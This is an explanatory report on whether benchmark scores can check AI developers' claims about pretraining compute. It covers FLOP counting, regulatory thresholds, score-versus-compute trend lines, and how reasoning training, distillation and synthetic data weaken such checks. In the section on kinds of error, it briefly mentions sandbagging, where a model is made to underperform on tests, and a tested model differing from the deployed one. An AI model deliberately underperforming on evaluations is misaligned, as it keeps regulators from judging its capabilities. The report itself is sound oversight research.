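# Reasoning models and the use of benchmark scores to check claims about pretraining compute

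## How a benchmark score is used to check a compute claim

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training the largest language models of 2024 took more than 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders care about training compute because, for most of the field's recent history, more compute has meant a more capable model. Governments use it to identify models that may need oversight, and researchers use it to track the industry.

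Most compute figures come from the developers. Outsiders can rarely inspect the machines, but they can test the finished model. If it does far better on standard tests than other models with the same reported compute, the reported figure may be too low. This capability-plausibility check worked tolerably well while developers improved their models mainly by making the main training run bigger. Since late 2024 they have also trained models to reason at length before answering, which raises scores with little extra compute in the main run, so the check may now be less reliable.

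### Tokens, parameters and the stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to predict the next token. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released for public download in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text (15.6 trillion tokens, for Llama 3.1 405B). Post-training is everything after that. It includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI, a research institute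 that tracks trends in AI. The distinction between "training compute" and "pretraining compute" therefore hardly mattered then, but it does now.

Inference is the stage after training, when the model reads a prompt and generates an answer token by token while its weights stay fixed.

### Two counting rules

Almost every compute estimate for a language model relies on two calculations from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

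A forward pass, which runs the model on one token, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Nearly all the work is matrix multiplication, which uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. Generating a token therefore takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of parameters in use.

Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change to reduce the error. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass: 2 FLOP per weight to carry the error signal back through the layers, and 2 more to compute that weight's own correction. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which gives

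training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where D is the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B that is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure that Meta published.

The rule leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The omitted part grows with the length of the text but is usually small. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimated the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 operations with the rule and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed count, a difference of about 6%. They warn that training mostly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more would require the detailed count.

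The common mixture-of-experts design sends each token through only a few of a model's many sub-networks, so N must count only the active parameters, those that each token uses. DBRX, a mixture-of-experts model from Databricks, has 36 billion active parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting every stored weight would inflate this estimate. Inference compute also depends on active parameters, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) calculates it as 2 × active parameters × all tokens processed, including prompt tokens.

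By the two rules, generating three tokens takes about as much compute as training on one. A 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B takes roughly 8 × 10^14 FLOP. This is trivial compared with the training run, but the total becomes significant when very many people ask for many long answers.

Training compute can also be estimated without knowing the model's design, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed they achieved, typically 20% to 60%. The two methods don't always agree, so even an honest compute figure is somewhat uncertain. For Llama 3 70B, Epoch AI got 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP from parameters and tokens and 9.8 × 10^24 from chip-hours, and settled on the geometric mean, 7.9 × 10^24. According to Erben and colleagues, the two estimates usually differ by at most a factor of two.

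### Who reports compute, and why a false figure matters

Some developers publish their training compute, but many don't. The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the figure and show the documentation to the authorities on request. EU law also presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and statutes in California, New York and Illinois set a threshold of 10^26, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), so an accurate pretraining figure can still leave the legal total uncertain.

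A provider whose model is just over a legal compute threshold has a reason to report a figure just under it. In the EU, providers above the threshold must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Providers also have a commercial motive to understate compute, because a low figure makes them look efficient. The dispute over the costs that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published for its models was largely about suspected understatement. Overstating compute brings no advantage under these laws, though a company that markets itself on scale might be tempted to do so.

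Regulators can start by asking for both estimates and comparing them. The Commission's guidelines accept either method, within a 30% margin of error, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Erben and colleagues suggest that a mismatch of more than tenfold between the two would be evidence of non-compliance. But the provider supplies the inputs to both, and Erben and colleagues concede that the comparison can't catch a provider whose false numbers are consistent with each other. Anyone outside California's regulator is in an even weaker position. To say which models exceeded the state's threshold, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy think tank, had to cite outside analysts' estimates.

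A score-based check has the attraction that the investigator needs nothing from the provider except access to the model.

### The check, step by step

Erben and colleagues propose using benchmark scores to check compute claims in EU enforcement. They reason that loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, falls smoothly as pretraining compute rises. Loss also predicts scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, so a regulator could estimate a model's pretraining compute from its score. A model that scores unusually well for its reported compute would get a closer look. They also think spot checks could be useful for models whose reported compute is far below the threshold.

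Five benchmarks come up repeatedly in this literature:

- GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each, and GPQA Diamond is its most carefully vetted subset.
- MATH Level 5 is the hardest of five grades in a collection of school competition problems.
- AIME is a yearly American school mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number.
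- MMLU-Pro is a harder version of a broad multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, with up to ten options per question.
- SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, each with a single correct answer, that tests recall.

The investigator first gives the same test to a set of models whose compute has been disclosed or estimated, though some of these figures are rough estimates. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% confidence interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. Its figure for Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, combines a press report that training cost under 20 million euros with a guessed rental price for the chips. Many closed models have no figure. The reference set therefore relies heavily on developers who disclose their compute, and on those disclosures being accurate.

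The investigator then plots score against the logarithm of compute and fits a straight line, because each tenfold increase in compute adds a roughly constant number of points. The slope of the line, b, is the number of points gained per tenfold increase. The line can hold only in the middle of the score range, because the weakest models score near chance and the strongest are near the maximum.

Then the investigator places the suspect model on the plot at its claimed compute and reads off the gap between its actual score and the line. The compute that the score implies is

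implied compute ≈ claimed compute × 10^(gap ÷ b)

If scores rise 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a model 12 points above the trend line appears to have used ten times the claimed amount, and one 6 points above it appears to have used about three times the claimed amount. The score itself is seldom the least reliable part of this check. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA Diamond scores with its independent runs and found that most agreed closely.

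Last, the investigator checks whether the gap is larger than the scatter, which is how far models with accurately reported compute usually fall from the line. A 12-point gap is strong evidence against the claim if those models stay within 3 points of the line, but unremarkable if they are often 15 points away.

### What the fits looked like

Jean-Stanislas Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (2025), published by Epoch AI, gives the best-known worked example. On GPQA Diamond, scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute above 10^24 FLOP. Below that level, most models do little better than chance. On MATH Level 5, scores rise faster, by about 17 points per tenfold increase, but individual models fall much further from the trend line.

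These slopes are shallow for checking a compute claim. On GPQA Diamond, understating compute by a factor of two shifts the expected score by only 3.6 points, and the Commission's 30% margin corresponds to about 1.4 points. Epoch AI lists a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points for most of its GPQA scores, which does not include real differences between models.

Models trained with similar amounts of compute can score very differently. In a snapshot of Epoch AI's data from late 2024, Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 are both listed at about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, yet they scored 29% and 43% on GPQA Diamond. That 14-point gap is larger than the gain expected from a tenfold increase in compute. The gap is wider on MATH Level 5, where Llama 3 70B scored 22% and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 58%, although they used almost identical compute, 7.9 and 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Estimating compute from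 these scores alone, at 17 points per tenfold increase, would suggest that the two models differed by more than a hundredfold.

Part of the spread comes from the models' release dates. Epoch AI notes that newer models such as Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 beat older ones trained with the same compute, and attributes this to algorithmic progress, meaning better data, designs and training methods that get more out of each FLOP. Using an older model as the reference therefore overstates a newer model's compute. Llama 3.1 70B scored 45% on GPQA Diamond with about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. An investigator who used GPT-4 as the reference would take Llama's 12-point lead to mean ten times GPT-4's compute, which is about 27 times Epoch AI's estimate for Llama. The reference models have to be about the same age as the model being checked,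 which leaves fewer to choose from.

Combining benchmarks into one score helps somewhat. Erben and colleagues favour this approach, noting that compute predicts average performance across many tasks better than performance on any single task.

### Two kinds of lie and two kinds of mistake

A score above the line suggests understated compute, and a score below it suggests overstated compute. The evidence is much weaker in the second case, because inefficient training or problems during testing can also lower a score. Yi-1.5-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored 6% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's runs, when random guessing would earn 25%. Epoch AI attributes below-chance results to models misunderstanding the question format, so the 6% is not good evidence that 01.AI overstated its compute.

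The investigator can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is accusing an honest developer whose model happens to be good for its compute, perhaps because of cleaner data or heavy practice on similar questions. A missed lie is clearing a developer who misreported. A looser cut-off reduces false alarms but increases missed lies. Suppose the GPQA line ran midway between Qwen1.5 72B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, so that each was 7 points away from it. A cut-off loose enough not to flag DeepSeek-Coder-V2 would also miss a developer with a typical model who understated its compute nearly fourfold. Deliberate evasion makes missed lies more likely. Erben and colleagues mention sandbagging, in which a developer makes a model underperform on the test, and the possibility that the tested model differs from the one customers get.

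How much harm each mistake does depends on what follows an alarm. A regulator can tolerate quite a few false alarms if each one only prompts a request for chip logs, but not if each one leads straight to a public accusation.

These numbers mostly describe the period before reasoning models, which do not fit the earlier relationship between compute and benchmark scores. Epoch AI's trend lines leave out many of the top performers, including OpenAI's o1, the first well-known reasoning model, because no one outside OpenAI had a compute figure for it. The late-2024 data list a GPQA Diamond score of 70% for o1-preview, an early version of o1, compared with 51% for Llama 3.1 405B, but give no compute figure for o1-preview.

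## Why one score no longer points to one amount of pretraining compute

A benchmark score corresponds to one amount of pretraining compute only if the suspect model and the reference models differ mainly in pretraining compute. Since late 2024, they have also differed in how much reinforcement learning (RL) they received, how long they reason before answering, and how much they learned from stronger models.

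### Five inputs, one score

In symbols, a model's score now looks something like

score = f(P, R, T, Q, U)

P is pretraining compute, and R is the compute the developer spent on RL. T is the number of tokens the model generates per answer, including its reasoning. Q is the quality of any stronger model, or teacher, whose outputs went into the training data. U is the set of tools the model can use during the test, such as a code interpreter or web search.

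If the last four inputs are held fixed, the old graph applies again. The investigator can switch off the tools and can often limit how long the model thinks. But R and Q were set during the model's development, and outsiders know only what the developer publishes about them.

The formula for implied compute therefore needs another term. Let e be the points that RL, long answers, a teacher and tools earned for this model, beyond what they earned for the reference models. Then

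implied compute ≈ claimed compute × 10^((gap − e) ÷ b)

For example, a model 12 points above the GPQA Diamond line seems to have used ten times the claimed amount of pretraining compute if e is zero. If the developer replies that 10 of those points came from heavy RL, the remaining 2 imply only about 1.5 times the claimed amount, which is well within the usual scatter. Honest and dishonest developers can both give this reply, and the score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

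And e can be very large. OpenAI's o1 at high effort scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, against 48% for GPT-4o, its probable base model. On the old slope, that gap would correspond to about 260 times the pretraining compute. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. At that slope, 10% more pretraining would have added only about half a point. Plotting scores against R + P therefore doesn't fix the graph, because a FLOP of RL and a FLOP of pretraining don't raise the score by the same amount.

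Treating the inputs as separate contributions is also a simplification, because they affect each other. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured this for pretraining and RL using chess, where useful models are small enough to train many times. They pretrained models of up to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then ran RL on puzzles with a single correct solution. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the scores roughly followed

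score ≈ h(L) + g × log10(R ÷ R₀)

where L is the loss after pretraining, h is a fitted curve that rises as L falls, R₀ is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, and g is the gain from a tenfold increase in RL. Models that had seen more pretraining tokens had a higher g, so they got more out of each FLOP of RL. For an investigator the trouble is that L and R are both unknown, and many pairs of values give the same score.

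### What an RL run does and what it costs

The loop below is the one DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, as set out in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*.

1. The developer draws a batch of problems, typically in mathematics or code, whose answers a program can check.
2. The model writes several answers to each problem.
3. The program marks each answer, by comparing the final result with the known one or by running tests on the code. Sometimes another model does the marking.
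4. The developer's software rescales the marks within each group, subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If 2 of 8 answers are right, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.
5. The software changes the weights so that the positively marked answers become likelier and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the current model.

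The loop then repeats with new problems, for thousands of steps in R1's case. If all 8 answers are wrong, their marks are identical, so the model learns nothing from that group in step 4.

Steps 2 and 5 do most of the arithmetic. By the usual counting rules, writing an answer takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Training on it takes another 6, because the training software runs the finished answer through the model again before the backward pass. If the developer samples each token once and trains on it once,

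RL compute ≈ 8 × N × D

where N is again the number of active parameters and D is now the number of generated tokens (steps × problems per step × answers per problem × average length). *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same count.

The RL stage of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, had 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 answers per problem. Epoch AI guesses that the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, for a total of about 460 million tokens and roughly 5 × 10^19 FLOP. That is less than 0.01% of the model's pretraining compute.

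Pretraining takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and RL on the same model uses as much compute as pretraining once the model has generated three quarters as many tokens as it was pretrained on. For Llama 3.1 405B that would be 11.7 trillion tokens, or more than a billion answers of 10,000 tokens each.

The 8 is only a rule of thumb. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) has the general form, 2 × N × sampled tokens + 6 × N × trained tokens, and real runs depart from the simple case in several ways:

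- Many runs also compare the model with a frozen reference copy of itself. This takes another forward pass and raises the factor to 10, as in Shen and colleagues' accounting. It rises to 12 if the software computes the old model's probabilities in a separate pass, according to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026).
- Epoch AI's factor for R1 is also 8, but it comes from 4 + 4. DeepSeek's attention design makes long answers more expensive to generate, and Epoch AI doesn't charge for a second forward pass.
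- A model trained to act as an agent, working through a task in many steps, may process far more tokens than it trains on. In a run described in *Divergent Paths* (2026), generation took 89% of the FLOP and training only 11%. That works out at about 24 tokens read or written for each token trained on, and a factor of about 55 per trained token.
- A grading model adds its own cost. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter grader. By their formula, marking an answer costs more than twice as much as writing it.

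Wilhelm and Kao recommend that developers publish the split between generation, training and grading along with the total, because runs with the same total can behave quite differently. So even a published R is only a rough guide to what the RL achieved.

### How much RL developers now do

OpenAI has not published R for any of its models. When it announced o3, it showed a graph of AIME scores against training compute, with o3 at ten times o1's compute. Epoch AI interprets the axis as showing only RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the graph had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on AIME, which would be very unlikely if the axis showed total training compute.

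o3 came four months after o1. DeepSeek's R1, which scored about as well as o1, used RL compute equal to roughly 20% of its base model's pretraining. In 2025 Epoch AI reasoned that if RL compute started from about R1's level and kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up with the total compute of the largest training runs by 2026. After that it could grow only as fast as training compute as a whole, then around fourfold a year.

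Later reports fit the forecast for some developers. xAI announced in July 2025 that it had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. It also used equal amounts of compute for RL and pretraining, according to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025). Epoch AI put the total at 246 million Nvidia H100 hours, or about $490 million.

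Equal spending on pretraining and RL need not mean equal FLOP, though. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips run at 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining, and at 5–20% (main text) or 1–10% (appendix) in RL. If xAI was counting chip-hours, Grok 4's RL may have used several times fewer FLOP than its pretraining.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, is an extreme case. For its Composer 1.5 model, it scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model as before, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of the company's announcement. Post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model, according to the tech blog Digital Applied.

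For Composer 2, Cursor switched to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and added some further pretraining and then large-scale RL (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). Its successor, announced in May 2026 in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, used the same Kimi checkpoint and 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, citing Cursor's launch graphic, reports that about 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute went into Cursor's own additional training. If the total includes Moonshot's pretraining, Cursor added between five and six times the compute of the original run. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on a coding-agent index. An investigator who saw that ranking and knew only Kimi K2.5's pretraining figure would have good reason to suspect, wrongly, that the figure was too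 low.

Something similar may be true of OpenAI. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the GPT-4o base. If they are right, three models with quite different benchmark scores came from the same pretraining run.

R is hard to guess, as two projects from smaller developers show. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 763 GPU-hours of RL, about 3% of the roughly 25,000 used in its main phase of continued pretraining, in which a developer pretrains an existing model further. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 1,697 GPU-hours for its main RL stage, about five times the 327 used for continued pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training combined.

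Even if we knew R, we couldn't determine e, because nobody outside the companies has a reliable figure for how many points a tenfold increase in RL compute adds at large scale. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated 16 to 17 points from OpenAI's o1 graph, where 100 times more RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to about 66%. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the graph has no numbers on its compute axis and that a better RL algorithm more than doubled the slope in a smaller study.

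### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the best-known case of a better model trained with less compute. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used around 100 times the training compute of the one before. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, but did better at coding and search.

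Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning methods then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, at a far lower cost. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could now match an older model with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. Its illustrative figures are $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training for GPT-4.5, compared with $20 million and $2 million using the newer methods.

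Post-training compute is the same in both cases. One model needs less pretraining compute because its method is better, so even P and R together don't determine the score. An investigator who used GPT-4.5 as the reference would wrongly accuse the developer of the model with less pretraining of hiding nine tenths of it.

OpenAI has not published compute figures for either model, and Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data that varies with the benchmark. Epoch AI also doesn't think OpenAI had found a permanent way to avoid large pretraining runs, and it expected GPT-6, then unreleased, to use more compute than GPT-4.5. A smaller model suited OpenAI at the time because scaling post-training takes many experiments, which cost more on a bigger model, and OpenAI was short of time and suitable training data. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve.

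### Compute that the reported run leaves out

A developer can report P and R accurately and still leave out much of the compute behind a score, because some of the computation happens in other models.

In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher, often by matching the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. This uses compute to train the teacher, run it to produce the student's training material, and train the student. Current rules typically count only the student's training, according to Epoch AI, and that can take far less compute than training the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Meta's small and mid-sized Llama 4 models learned in a similar way from a much larger model, Behemoth.

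Synthetic data is text that one model writes for another to train on. Microsoft had GPT-4o write much of the training text for phi-4, the base of Phi-4-reasoning, and generating it took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pretraining. Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case. Counting that compute as pretraining would raise the expected GPQA Diamond score by only about 1.2 points. If the synthetic text helped phi-4 by more than that, the rest of the benefit came from GPT-4o's own training, which phi-4's compute total doesn't include.

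Epoch AI concludes that a good benchmark score is also weak evidence of how much compute a developer used for reasoning training. Phi-4-reasoning's tiny RL stage came after fine-tuning on reasoning examples from OpenAI's o3-mini. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scores about as well as o1 and R1, but its RL stage used less than 1% as much compute as its base model's pretraining. It too had first been trained on a stronger model's outputs, in this case R1's.

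A third omission from compute thresholds is the compute used to build reward models, which score answers in RL when no simple program can. Training one can require generating and scoring millions of answers. OpenAI researchers credited a "universal verifier" and reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Rules differ on whether developers must count the compute used to generate synthetic data. The EU's AI Act counts it, but President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, did not. Epoch AI also leaves it out of its compute estimates, so some points on the reference line already exclude this compute.

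Companies also use compute for experiments before the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For two Chinese developers, over slightly different periods, they estimate 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. MiniMax's higher share would make sense if it could skip experiments by learning from others. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation. Denain and Wu don't draw a firm conclusion from three companies.

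### What a strong base still tells the investigator

Some people go further and conclude that pretraining scale hardly matters any more. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, says pretraining scale has been "decoupled from frontier AI capability" and cites GPT-5 as proof.

In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, and found that GPT-4.5 scored about as well as its pretraining compute predicted, if not better. Larger pretraining runs still worked, but developers had found cheaper ways to improve their models.

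RL also works less well on a weak model, which gets almost every hard problem wrong and so usually leaves step 4 of the loop with nothing to reward. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, RL from weakly pretrained models brought limited gains. As the total compute budget for their 20-million-parameter model grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32%, which still left most of the compute to the earlier stages. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) similarly finds by calculation that pretraining takes the largest share when a developer divides one budget among all the stages. Cursor's 85% doesn't contradict this, because Moonshot had already pretrained the base model.

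This answers Grogan, and it also limits how much of a score a developer can attribute to RL. Someone who claims a top score from a very small pretraining run, with no teacher model, is probably not telling the truth. But this gives the investigator only a rough lower limit on pretraining compute, and the task was to distinguish a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP from one of 2 × 10^25.

In the chess experiments, the more RL the models had, the more closely their scores followed pretraining loss. The rank correlation was 0.93 at the lowest amount of RL compute and 0.99 at the highest, and scores from before RL followed the loss less closely than scores after a lot of RL. So RL doesn't seem to remove the effect of pretraining on scores, provided the investigator compares models that had the same amount of RL. Shen and colleagues could do this because they ran every stage themselves, using the same kind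 of data and the same recipe. They found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text, but nobody has shown it for commercial models from different companies.

Where the law counts RL compute, as California's does, a developer that attributes a high score to RL also raises its own legal compute total. Suppose it says that 5 × 10^25 FLOP of RL explains the score of a model with 100 billion active parameters. That amount counts towards the total, and by the formula above it implies about 60 trillion generated tokens, which should have left records. Attributing the score to a teacher model adds far less to the total, because the teacher's training doesn't usually count towards the student's.

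## What comparisons across published models show

Outsiders can't measure how many points a company's model gained from RL, long answers, a teacher model or tools. Researchers have therefore surveyed released models to see how large such gains usually are and how high a score can go at a given amount of pretraining compute. These surveys take little work because most of the scores already exist. But the researchers didn't control how developers trained their models, so any two models usually differ in several ways at once.

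### Compute-equivalent gain

Epoch AI asked how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It calls the answer, expressed as a multiple, the compute-equivalent gain, and calculates it in four steps:

1. Take one developer's family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute.
2. Choose a reasoning model and the ordinary model it probably grew out of.
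3. Find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide that by the ordinary model's pretraining compute.

At high reasoning effort, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond and 95% on MATH Level 5, compared with 48% and 50% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimated that the gain on GPQA Diamond was equivalent to using about 9 times as much pretraining compute. Across GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME exam, the typical estimate was about 10 times, with individual estimates ranging from 1 to 100 times.

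On Epoch AI's earlier pooled trend line, GPQA scores rise 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, so the same 29-point gap corresponds to about 260 times the compute. For the gap to correspond to only 9 times the compute, scores on the GPT curve must rise about 30 points per tenfold increase.

The choice of models accounts for some of this. The pooled line includes models from many developers, some of whom got modest scores from a lot of compute while others did well with little. Epoch AI lists Mistral Large at 34% with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V2 at 42% with less than a tenth of that compute. Pairs like this flatten the line, as do errors in the compute figures, which move points sideways. The GPT models all come from one developer, but OpenAI's newer models had better data and methods as well as more compute, and the curve attributes all of the improvement to compute. This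 makes the curve too steep and the estimated gain too small, a risk that Epoch AI acknowledges. The GPT curve also relies on estimates of OpenAI's compute.

The estimate also depends on the shape of the fit. A straight line adds the same number of points for each tenfold increase in compute, while an S-curve is steepest near the middle of the range, where GPT-4o scored. The straight line gives absurd results on MATH Level 5. At 17 points per tenfold increase, the rise from 50% to 95% would correspond to more than 400 times the compute, and the line would soon pass 100%.

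A slope measured within one training recipe avoids some of these problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single ability scale. It then modelled ability as k × ln(compute) + b within three families of Llama models, each containing several sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Here k is the slope and b stands for the quality of the methods. GPT-4o has an ability of 1.77 on this scale and o1-high has 2.28, so the gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.51 ÷ k). The average slope, 0.168, gives a factor of about 21. The slopes of the individual families range from 0.12, which gives a factor of 70, to 0.20, which gives 13.

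The same jump therefore corresponds to 9, 21 or 260 times the compute, depending on the slope. An investigator who takes the gain from one fit and the slope from another will get a badly wrong estimate. Suppose she allows o1 a tenfold gain for reasoning but uses the pooled line, where tenfold corresponds to only 12 points. The other 17 points then seem unexplained, and she concludes that OpenAI used 26 times as much pretraining compute as it did.

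Epoch AI also compared Claude models, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training. Its central estimate of the gain was again about 10 times. Because customers can switch Claude 3.7's extended thinking on and off, Epoch AI could also divide the gain between training and longer answers. It found that they contributed about equally, which means roughly 3 times each, multiplying to about 10. Extended thinking increased output tokens 10- to 20-fold. The division is not clean, because Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with thinking switched off.

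Epoch AI couldn't repeat the exercise for most other developers. It had too few data points for Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok, and no compute estimates for Gemini.

Gains also depend on the benchmark. With the largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain on the mock AIME was four times its gain on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI compared pairs of reasoning and ordinary models on all the benchmarks it tracks. Scores rose by more than 5 points on most benchmarks, but essentially did not improve on about 10% of them. Reasoning barely helped on a creative writing test or on GeoBench, in which the model guesses where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI suspects that RL helps most where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics.

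### The best scores at a given compute

To judge how high an honest developer could score with an unusually good recipe, an investigator needs the top of the range of scores at each amount of compute, not the average gain. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the top of that range from thousands of models that anyone can download.

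Zhang and colleagues started with about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on the same six tests for every model, which closed in March 2025. They added about 2,400 more, released between April 2024 and March 2026, which they tested with the leaderboard's procedure. Many of these are versions of the same few base models that companies or hobbyists had post-trained further. Zhang and colleagues assigned each version the pretraining compute of its base model.

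For each benchmark they then fitted a capability boundary, the score that only the best 2% of models at a given compute exceed:

boundary(C) = y₀ + L × S(a + β × log10 C)

C is pretraining compute, and S is an S-curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The fitted curve starts at y₀, levels off at y₀ + L, and never falls, because β can't be negative. The fitting method penalises the curve 49 times as heavily for passing below a model as for passing the same distance above it, so only about 2% of the models end up above the curve. Zhang and colleagues preferred this to using the single best score because a top score can come from luck or from training on the test questions.

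They give these values for a model with 10^24 FLOP of pretraining:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Stable over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42.4% | yes |
| MMLU-Pro | broad academic knowledge | 56.3% | yes |
| MuSR | reasoning about short stories | 53.5% | yes |
| BBH | a mixture of hard puzzles and language tasks | 70.0% | yes |
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 82.8% | less so |
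| MATH Level 5 | competition mathematics | 53.9% | no, rising |

To test stability, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods by date, fitted the boundary on one period and checked it against the next. A perfect boundary would have 98% of the newer models below it. On the four stable benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of 98%. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, more than 2% of the newer models scored above the boundary in the earliest comparison. The boundaries also held for the newly tested models, except for several that scored above the mathematics boundary.

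Compute helps somewhat in predicting the top scores. A flat boundary that ignored compute missed its target share among newer models by an average of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve.

The contrast between mathematics and knowledge is clearest when model size is held fixed. For a model with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the boundary on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to only 52%, and larger models kept their advantage. Better post-training can make a small model excellent at competition mathematics without giving it a large model's knowledge. Knowledge probes, which estimate a model's size from its recall of obscure facts, rely on the same difference.

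### A one-sided test

An investigator can use the boundary to test a compute claim by running the suspect model through the leaderboard's procedure and flagging the claim if the score is above the boundary at the claimed compute. The investigator doesn't need to estimate how much RL the developer did, because the boundary reflects what the best post-training achieved on open models.

If a developer claims 10^24 FLOP for a model that scores 50% on GPQA and 90% on MATH Level 5, the model is 7.6 points above the boundary on GPQA and 36 points above it on MATH. The GPQA result is stronger evidence about the compute claim, despite the smaller margin.

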